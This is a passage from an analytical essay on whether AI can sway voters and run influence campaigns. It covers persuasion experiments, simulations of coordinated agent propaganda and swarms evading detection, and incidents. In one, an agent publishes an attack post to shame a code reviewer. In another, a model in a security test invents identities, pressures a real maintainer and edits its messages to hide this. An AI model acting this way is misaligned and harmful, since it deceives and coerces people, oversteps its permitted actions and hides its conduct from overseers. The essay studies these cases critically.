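Voters whose opinions have changed then hear competing messages. In the two weeks when Republicans' supporters spent $267 million on Senate races, Democrats' supporters spent $196 million. A voter who had talked to a chatbot in September would have heard its arguments answered on television, by friends and by the other side's canvassers before she voted.

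Some of the effect fades even when nobody argues back. In an experiment from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans talked either to a chatbot that represented the opposing party or to one that discussed cats and dogs. The political conversation made people about 10 points warmer towards the other party, but most of that effect disappeared within a week. The remaining effect was strongest among the most extreme partisans, which suggests that party loyalty doesn't always protect people from persuasion. Changes in policy attitudes seem to last somewhat longer than changes in warmth, perhaps because people remember an argument better than a mood.

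### The cost of a persuaded voter

Campaigns have to pay for attention, and Chen and colleagues examined whether a chatbot is a good way to spend the money. They first compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

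They then estimated the cost of using each method outside a survey. When people weren't paid, $199.74 of adverts on Meta produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including computing costs. If the lasting effect is 5 percentage points, 100 conversations gain five supporters, at about $74 each. Offering people $1 lowered the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

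Chen and colleagues doubted that a distracted viewer would respond to a video advert as a paid participant does. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the laboratory effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced their estimate of the effect from 5 points to 0.05. At five cents a view, each new supporter would cost $100.

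This comparison flatters the chatbot, because the researchers did not reduce its effect at all. They acknowledge this as a limitation. The last column below shows what happens if both methods keep 14% of their laboratory effect instead:

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per supporter, Chen and colleagues | Cost per supporter if both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
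| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific members | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The equal discount is probably too large for the chatbot, because people who choose to talk to one are paying attention, while many viewers of an advert are not. But the order reverses completely, so the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends on how well each method works outside the laboratory, which nobody has measured properly. Newer models may also be more persuasive than those Chen and colleagues tested. A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who now supports a policy, but she may not change her vote.

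Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and recruiting all of them would yield about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000, if the rest of the country responded as the first 8,253 people did.

### Will the limits hold?

AI may continue to have no visible effect on elections because most of these limits are old and have little to do with technology. Voters remained busy, loyal and exposed to both sides after campaigns began using telephones, television and social media. AI can make better arguments, but it doesn't give voters more time to listen to them. Once both parties have good chatbots, much of their work may also cancel out.

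Still, campaigns are looking for ways to reach more people. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would eventually call voters to persuade them to support the party's candidates (Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026)). Voters would not have to seek out a chatbot, but they could hang up as easily as they can on a volunteer.

Daily chatbot use is a more serious challenge to the old limits, because people who already talk to a chatbot about recipes and work don't need an advert to bring them to it. Hundreds of millions of people use one each week. If half the electorate regularly discussed politics with a chatbot that argued for one side, the lower rows of the reach table would become relevant. Rival campaigns would also find it hard to respond, because they can't join a voter's private conversation the way they can buy airtime next to an opponent's advert.

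*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, only 8% of American adults had told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Most political questions in the chatbot records that researchers examined were factual, such as when the election was. If that entire 8% had instead had one fully persuasive conversation months before the vote, the average shift would have been about 0.14 points.

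The 8% may understate AI's reach. In a survey by a foundation linked to American political consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary (The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026)). But reading a summary takes a few seconds, and no experiment suggests that it has as large an effect as a 14-minute argument.

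Reaching many people also isn't enough if the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a side moved people at least as much as political adverts usually do. When the same models simply discussed the topic, they had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Someone who asks their usual chatbot about a candidate is therefore unlikely to encounter the kind of persuasion that produced the 12.9-point effect unless a person has told the chatbot to take a side.

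The company that runs a popular chatbot could give that instruction without paying for adverts or recruitment. If half the electorate had ten conversations each, the table gives a lasting shift of between 1.8 and 9 points, depending on how much the effects of repeated conversations add up. Pollsters would probably notice a shift of 9 points but could easily miss one of 1.8, since the usual margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people is about 3 points.

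## Can AI agents run a campaign when people give them only the goal?

A campaign that cannot get voters to open a chatbot could send AI agents to the places where voters already talk. In the influence operations exposed in 2026, people still opened the accounts, ordered the posts and looked for an audience. Simulations suggest that agents can take over the writing, posting and coordination once somebody sets the goal, but the audiences in those simulations were also language models. In the best-known trial on real people who did not know they were reading AI-written comments, the researchers checked every comment before posting it.

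### Ten agents and a hashtag

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They told ten of the agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only those ten knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 leaned towards the campaign's views and half leaned against them.

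In each of 50 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others. It could then post, comment, re-share, follow someone or stay silent. The researchers tested the ten influence agents under three conditions. In the first, the agents knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds, in which each agent read a summary of recent results and proposed three ideas. A separate agent then ranked the five most popular ideas and sent them to the group.

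| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of influence agents' re-shares that went to one another | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Density of links among influence agents | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of their posts (0.61 to 0.64 for ordinary agents) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared (0.11 for ordinary agents) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Share of all original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
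| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Density is the share of possible links that exist, where an agent links to another by commenting on or re-sharing its posts. Ten agents have 90 possible links, so the rise in density means that the number of links grew from about 68 to 81 when the agents knew their teammates.

These are averages over ten runs of each condition. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) ran each condition only three times in the first version of the study, which has the same title. The figures for the influence agents' re-shares of one another were almost the same in that version, at 0.82, 0.96 and 0.94. The hashtag figures, including the standard deviations, are identical in both versions, so they may still come from the original three runs.

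The goal alone accounted for most of the re-sharing among the influence agents. Even when they didn't know who their teammates were, 83% of their re-shares went to one another. If they had picked accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%, since each agent had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts. The figure was so much higher because an agent looking for posts that praise the candidate will mostly find posts by the other agents with the same instruction.

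Ordinary agents who leaned towards the campaign mostly took up the hashtag before they had seen more than ten of its posts, while opponents needed to see many more. Better coordination brought the campaign more re-shares, but not more comments or a more diverse audience.

### Why knowing one's teammates did almost as much as discussion

Orlando and colleagues think the agents learned from one another by imitation. An agent could see which of its teammates' posts had done well, and copy or re-share them. Its feed gave it much of the information a meeting would have. One agent explained a re-share by saying the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates". Such explanations may not describe what caused the agents' choices, but they fit what the agents did.

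A simpler reason is that the researchers told the agents to coordinate. The instructions that named each agent's teammates also told it to coordinate actively with them, adding that "coordination is not optional". Orlando and colleagues describe the conditions as differing only in the information available to the agents, but the first two also differ in this instruction. Comparing them therefore doesn't separate the effect of knowing the names from the effect of being told to coordinate. A further condition that supplied the names without the instruction would separate the two effects.

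A short instruction can affect how agents coordinate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, groups of agents played a guessing game without talking to each other. Agents with distinct personas began to complement one another when researchers also instructed them to think about what the others might do.

The small group also left little room for discussion to help, because the agents already sent 96% of their re-shares to teammates. On measures with more room to rise, discussion made more difference than "almost as much" implies. The overlap in what the agents re-shared rose by 0.03 when they knew their teammates and by 0.08 when they also held discussions. In a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them working for the campaign, the gains were 0.04 and 0.12. Discussion therefore added little to how much the agents re-shared within their team, but it did help them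 promote the same posts.

### Did this happen without human direction?

The University of Southern California announced the study in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), under a headline that ends "Without Human Direction". The announcement later explains that a government or political operative sets the goal and designates the agents as a team. The Washington Times (2026) was more careful, reporting that the agents worked without direction "once a bad actor has set the goal" and that the study does not suggest AI starts influence operations spontaneously.

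The researchers set the campaign's goal. They chose the candidate, the hashtag and the team, and wrote an instruction that began by calling each agent a state-sponsored operator. Unlike in most of the exposed operations, nobody approved individual posts, but the study didn't test whether AI would try to influence people without being asked. The agents' freedom within the campaign was also limited, because a random draw helped determine which kinds of action they took in each round. The model then wrote the content.

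Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said the study showed that automated campaigns are "already technically possible". His claim is fair for the writing and the coordination. But in the study, one account in five belonged to the campaign, no moderator removed any of the campaign's accounts, and the ordinary users ran on the same model as the campaigners. Orlando and colleagues accept most of these limits and say their results compare the conditions rather than estimate real-world impact.

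### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a campaign might develop. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Unlike older bot networks, which repeat a script, a swarm could give each account its own voice and history, and keep it in a community for months before it posts anything political.

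Their central worry is manufactured consensus. If a resident reads 100 posts in favour of the library tax, she may reasonably take them as evidence that her neighbours have thought about it and mostly approve. The inference depends on the posts being independent. A standard formula shows how quickly their value falls when they are not:

*independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of posts and *r* is the correlation between their authors' errors. If *r* is 0, the 100 posts count as 100 independent opinions. If *r* is 0.1 because the neighbours read the same newspaper, they count as about nine. If one operator's agents wrote them all, *r* is 1 and they count as one. Even a sensible resident can go wrong if she mistakes the agents' posts for her neighbours'.

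The formula shows that she would overrate the evidence, but not how far she would change her mind. Schroeder and colleagues say that citizens update their opinions on peer norms more than on evidence. The conversation experiments found that factual claims did much of the persuading, though they did not test peer norms against facts. The other predicted harms have similar gaps between the reasoning and the evidence:

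| Predicted harm | Reasoning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | People follow what their peers seem to think | Agents can produce the chorus in simulations, which had no human readers |
| Separate realities | Agents tailor misleading stories to each community, so communities find it harder to agree | Personal information added very little to persuasion in the 2025 UK experiments |
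| Contaminated chatbots | Fabricated text gets into training data | Tests of the Pravda network disagree |
| Harassment | Thousands of personas abuse a journalist or politician, who withdraws from public life | An extension from human trolling |
| Retreat from public debate | People who can't tell who is real stop trusting strangers and move to private groups | Schroeder and colleagues see this move under way, with some benefits |
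| Louder elites | Users and ranking software fall back on fame and follower counts | Mostly argument |
| Swayed turnout | Agents test messages on fringe groups and learn what gets people to vote or stay at home | Research on how people mobilise, not on swarms |
| Weaker institutions | Steady doubts about courts or election officials make emergency rule seem acceptable | Mostly argument |

Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims", and they name trends that could weaken them, such as greater reliance on verified news outlets.

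Schroeder and colleagues draw a comparison with the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They treat these results as a sign of how limited human operators were, and expect AI to lift the limits on cost and speed. But the operation may have failed because it reached mostly committed partisans, or because voters had better reasons for their choices. In either case, cheaper labour would not have made it succeed.

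They also expect swarms to improve themselves through millions of small tests. Software can write the variants quickly, but it has to wait for people to respond. If attitude ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives about 14,400 people per message to distinguish two messages whose effects differ by one point. Clicks and shares are much easier to collect, so a swarm would more likely learn what people click on than what changes their minds.

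The simulated campaigners also did not hide very well. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the influence agents' posts were far more alike than those of ordinary agents. Judging by the overlap measure, the influence agents were also about three times as likely to amplify the same material. Nobody had told them to avoid detection, and agents with that instruction might do better. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents with varied styles and rhythms could evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. But agents trying to avoid detection might also coordinate less, since accounts that avoid each other can't boost each other as often.

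### What can a simulated audience show about people?

Three of the researchers behind the swarm warning later helped build a much larger simulation, described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). In it, a campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the population to measuring the results. A "manager" model reviews progress and sends private guidance to the influence agents, which choose and write their own posts within the rules of each phase. The researchers set the phases and the conditions for moving between them.

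In the main tests, 1,000 influence agents tried to sway 10,000 simulated civilians. The researchers compared each run with a run of the same population without the campaign, and did this 13 times for each of two campaigns. One campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. The software also handled a further run with 100,000 civilians.

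It is tempting to multiply these results by ten and set them beside the effects on real people. But the civilians' attitudes move by a formula. When a civilian encounters a post, another model judges how relevant and persuasive it is, which way it points and how confident the reading is. If the post qualifies, the software calculates:

*change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × openness × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence*

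Suppose a persuasive post scores 0.5, the civilian's trust in its source is 0.6, the update rate is 0.1, the judge's confidence is 0.8 and the remaining terms are 1. The civilian's attitude then moves by 0.024 points. If the researchers had set the update rate at 0.2, it would have moved by 0.048. The size of the final shift therefore depends on numbers the researchers chose. The shift's statistical significance means that the simulator produces similar results when they run it again. Olejnik and colleagues state that the simulator does not estimate real-world persuasion.

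An alternative is to have a model play each audience member and answer questions about that person's views. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave 3,309 agents personas based on individual respondents to a large American survey. Another agent talked to each of them for 30 turns and tried to make one of the persona's beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how much the belief mattered to its persona, how much money and time the persona would give for it, how the persona felt about supporters and opponents, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war for the belief.

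The targets became more extreme on all these measures than targets who had a neutral conversation. The effect was larger when the influencer built on a belief the target already considered important, and it spread to related beliefs. Psychologists find similar patterns in people, which might encourage someone to use such agents as a cheap substitute for a survey panel.

Seckin and colleagues write that "AI agents are not models of humans", and several of their results support this. Conversations about less important beliefs, from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches", still increased the agents' stated willingness to go to war. Rewording the war question changed the results. Some agents dropped their persona and answered that they were a neutral AI with no feelings, time or money. Seckin and colleagues present the study as a warning about agents that act for people.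 If a personal assistant can spend its owner's money, an outsider who shifts its stated commitments could do harm without persuading the owner.

In the hashtag experiment, too, a model playing a voter may repeat a hashtag because the campaign's posts are now part of the text it is continuing. A person scrolling past the same posts might not read them. Giving the model a realistic biography does not solve this, because a simulated voter could match a real voter's survey answers and still respond quite differently to an argument.

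Researchers could test a simulated audience by using it to predict the results of an experiment on people, provided its model has not been given those results. It should predict roughly the right average effect, whose opinions change, how much of the change fades, and when there is no effect. For the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, it would have had to predict both the AI's large initial effect and how little of it remained months later. Until a simulation passes tests like this, it is more useful for studying the campaigners than the audience. It keeps a complete record of which accounts worked together, which investigators of a real platform rarely have, so researchers can use it to practise detecting coordinated accounts.

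### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Over several months from late 2024, the researchers posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there from accounts posing as ordinary users. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

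The system wrote some replies using only the post it was answering. For others, it also used the poster's likely age, sex, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their Reddit history. A third set imitated comments that had earned deltas before. Several comments included invented experiences. One account posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

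According to the researchers' draft, about 17% of the generic replies, 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of those written in the forum's style earned a delta, compared with about 3% of human comments. By this measure, the AI would be three to six times as persuasive as the forum's members. The tiny gain from personalisation is consistent with the UK experiments.

The comparison with people is weak, however. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI writers, and human comments on a forum include jokes, questions and replies typed in a few seconds. A person may publicly award a delta out of politeness or to concede a small point, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. People who ask strangers to change their view are also unusually willing to have it changed. The false biographies make it hard to tell how persuasive the arguments were on their own. The researchers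 decided not to publish after widespread criticism, so the draft never went through peer review.

The researchers said they wrote none of the comments but read each one before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, so a person approved every comment. The experiment suggests that AI can sway unwitting people in an ordinary online discussion, but it did not test whether AI can do so unattended.

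### Which steps have run unattended, and on whom

The studies together cover much of a campaign, though no single one covers all of it:

| Step | What AI has done without a person approving each action | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | Nothing, as people chose it every time | None |
| Planning | Proposed and ranked tactics, drafted narratives | Simulated |
| Writing and posting | Published posts and comments | Simulated |
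| Coordinating and adapting | Boosted teammates and copied what had worked | Simulated |
| Persuading one person in conversation | Chose the arguments and wrote every reply | Paid volunteers |
| Keeping accounts alive and winning a following | Gained followers on a platform without moderators | Simulated |

The conversation experiments are the strongest evidence that AI can influence real people without supervision, since no one checked the models' replies before participants read them. But those models did not have to compete for attention, and the agents in the simulations competed only for the attention of other agents.

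Connecting a persuasive model to a set of social media accounts takes little new technology, but keeping the accounts open and finding them an audience may be much harder. Researchers can't easily test this on an unsuspecting public without repeating what the Zurich team did, so the first good evidence may have to come from the logs of a real operation, if its operators leave any.

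## Have AI agents tried to influence people without being told to?

The agents in the simulations had instructions to persuade. But in two incidents from 2026, people had told agents to write code or solve a security puzzle, and each time an agent put pressure on a real person, a volunteer who refused to give way. One incident is well documented and the other is probably genuine. Nobody has shown that either attempt changed public opinion. People probably played a much larger part in the more famous stories, in which agents on a social network called Moltbook founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete.

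In each case, one has to establish who set the task, who chose to influence anyone, who saw the message and whether it worked.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun" proposed a change to make Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work with little supervision, and submitted the change through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who review proposed changes to Matplotlib, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported.

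Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and this task was also meant for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he spent longer writing up the task than he would have needed to fix the problem himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have refused the code from anyone.

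The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. It drew on research into Shambaugh and contained obvious factual errors. He took it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh worked out from GitHub's records that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared about eight hours into that period.

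The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent also had instructions to blog often about its work, so publishing a post was routine. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed that, after people complained, they told the agent only to "act more professional".

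OpenClaw gives each agent a text file that describes its personality, which both the operator and the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, to push back when necessary and not to let humans or AI bully it, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh finds it remarkable mainly how tame the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, and he saw no sign of any here.

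The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered the file. If the agent added it while revising its own personality, even the instruction to be combative came from the system. If the operator wrote it, a person had asked for a combative agent, but not for a published attack on anyone. So if the operator's account is true, the agent tried to influence people on its own initiative, though the file made this more likely.

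### Can the operator's account be trusted?

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The speed of the work supports the first explanation, because the research and long posts appeared too quickly for someone to have produced them by hand. The agent's polished prose was also unlike the operator's, which rambled and had spelling mistakes. A troll would probably have attacked more people instead of apologising after attacking one.

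There are good reasons for doubt. The operator is anonymous and could have invented both the statement and the personality file. The operator also left the agent running for days after the attack and never explained why. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, so there was money to be made from the story, although Shambaugh suspects outsiders created the coin. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

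The evidence is weak on that point. Regular activity over 59 hours shows that software was doing the work, since nobody stays at a keyboard that long, but one short message from the operator in the eighth hour would have left no trace in the pattern. Speed and writing style likewise suggest that a model wrote the post, but they don't show who wanted it written. The agent's full log, with every message it received and every change to its file, could settle the matter, but the public record covers only what it did on GitHub. The 75% figure is therefore a judgement by the man the agent attacked, although he sets out the evidence against it in detail.

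Even if nobody ordered the attack, the agent's aim is uncertain. It may have predicted that shaming Shambaugh would get its code accepted, which would make the attack a means to its task. Or the model may have imitated the many angry programmers in its training text because its file described it as a proud programmer. The attack would then be closer to a side effect than an attempt to get the code accepted.

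### Readers, and an article with invented quotations

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his own account or the full GitHub discussion. He doesn't think these readers were foolish, because the post was well made and checking every claim one reads would take far too long. Most of them probably knew that an AI had written it, since the agent complained in the post that Shambaugh had rejected its code because it was an AI. If they were credulous, it was because they accepted one side of a dispute without looking for the other.

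A quarter of the comments doesn't show how many people the post persuaded. People who comment are an unusual group, and some surely already believed that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Nobody asked readers for their opinion before and after they saw the post. Much of the audience probably also came from Shambaugh's own writing and from journalists, who were interested because an AI had apparently done this by itself.

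One of the articles, published by the technology site Ars Technica, attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocks AI systems from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised.

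A reporter used a tool without checking its output, and no person or agent set out to mislead the public. The error still put false words into a publication that many people trust, which MJ Rathbun could not do from its own blog. The harm was probably small, because the invented sentence that Shambaugh reproduces, a warning about agents publishing stories about people, is close to what he believes. He also regards the correction as evidence that reputation still works, since more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement and knew whom to hold to account, which they would not have known with an anonymous agent.

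### False identities during a security test

The second incident has much better records, because it happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

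In ten of the runs, an agent took actions that the test did not allow against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused real-world harm.

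The researchers had set the challenge, but nobody had told the agent to persuade or deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. This case fits the definition of own initiative more closely than the attack on Shambaugh, because the records link the pressure on the maintainer to the task. The invented identities are a small-scale version of the false consensus that researchers fear AI swarms could create.

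AISI lists several reasons for caution. The agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a setup mistake led an agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not be sure how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Two investigations published in October examined this further. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the behaviour as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably respect the limits it had been given. The technical study behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used simulated copies of the original test. It found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the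 simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, also replayed the incident. From one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attack was therefore repeatable for this model, but the 83% applies to an agent that had already tried other routes and failed. In the original test, about 21% of runs with Mythos 5 included any forbidden action, and the rate could be different again in ordinary use, with the filters on and no impossible puzzle.

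If the agent really believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it did not intend to deceive a real person. That matters for judging the model, but it matters less for whether AI influence needs human direction, because the maintainer faced the same pressure either way and no person had asked for it.

### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own work?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents could post. Within days, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread widely, and Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". If agents had done this unprompted, it would be a far bigger example of AI producing culture by itself than anything MJ Rathbun did.

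Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of the posts. Agents on OpenClaw wake at fixed intervals, usually every four hours or more, look at the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured how irregular each agent's posting was:

*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

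Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between its posts. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 0.18. Another agent's gaps are half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours. The average is again 4 hours, but the coefficient is 1.4. Li would class the first agent as autonomous and the second as influenced by a human.

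| Coefficient | Li's reading | Share of agents, first analysis | Share of agents, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The latest version of the study covers two weeks and 55,932 agents, but its shares leave out the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times. Its 54% figure is a share of agents, and a person who prompts an agent may not have written its post. Shambaugh instead cites the figure as an estimate of how much activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots.

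Li then traced six kinds of viral content to their first appearance. None came from a clearly autonomous agent. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion each began with agents whose timing was irregular. The first manifesto against humanity came from an agent in the unclear group. Such posts became about seven times rarer after Moltbook shut down for a few days and restarted, which Li takes as a sign that people had been keeping them going. Agents wrote about "my human" because the site's own instructions suggested the topic. The evidence on claims about a secret language was mixed.

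Those six viral stories are too few to show that autonomous agents were less likely than others to start one. If 15.3% of agents were autonomous and every agent was equally likely to start a viral story, there would still be about a 37% chance (0.847⁶) that none of the six came from an autonomous agent.

The classification can also fail to identify agents that act without human influence. Agents decide each time they wake whether to post, so the gaps between their posts will be uneven even if nobody intervenes. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time will have a coefficient of about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group. The shutdown could distort the figures much more. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one 44-hour gap from the shutdown has a coefficient of 1.5, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves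 out the shutdown.

Li relies on the shutdown as the main check on the method. Every agent lost its login, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that agents with attentive operators returned first because people had to log their agents back in. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the first days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents not needing anyone to reconnect them. The two explanations cannot both be right. Li also calls the shutdown 44 hours long, but the start and end times given are nearly 68 hours apart.

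In the larger dataset, Li found no significant link between irregular posting and signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional keywords, so these signs did not confirm the timing evidence either. Li acknowledges that a proper test of the method would need a set of posts whose origin was already known, and that there was none.

Even perfect timing data would show only what triggered a post, not who chose its subject. If someone wrote a personality file telling an agent to preach a new religion, then left it to post every four hours, that agent would count as autonomous under Li's method, although a person had chosen its goal. If someone told an agent to post immediately but let it pick the topic, the post would count as human influence.

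We can therefore have little confidence in the exact shares, but there are independent reasons to doubt that the agents acted alone. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran Moltbook's supposed 1.5 million agents. A flaw in the site let people post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. A Moltbook post proves spontaneous behaviour only if human involvement can be ruled out, and nobody has done so for the famous posts.

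The agents also seem to have had little influence on one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and that no account or shared reference stayed influential for long. The stories had more influence on people outside the site. Li reports that a cryptocurrency linked to the excitement rose 1,800%. Moltbook fits the sceptics' account better than any other case in this section, because people probably shaped many of the messages and the audience was ready to believe that machines were waking up.

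### Truth Terminal and the personas that users spread

Two other cases are harder to classify because people and AI systems shared the work. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, set up Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X. It posted crude jokes, pleas for money and teachings from a mock religion based on an old internet shock image. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency named after the religion. Truth Terminal promoted it, and within weeks the coins were worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper.

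Truth Terminal supplied much of the material, but Ayrey had a say in which of its posts went out, so a person at least partly chose the messages. The case therefore doesn't show that an AI system can win a following without human direction, though it does suggest that a person can win one while writing very little of the text.

It is the only one of these cases in which large numbers of people visibly acted on what an AI account promoted. But speculators had a reason to buy the coin even if they didn't believe in the religion or think highly of AI. They only had to expect that someone else would pay more the next day, and a story about an AI making itself rich was a good reason to expect that.

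Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, collects cases of people, mostly ChatGPT users, who came to believe that their chatbot had awakened as a being with a name and a mission. They posted the chatbot's manifestos, argued for AI rights, and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots.

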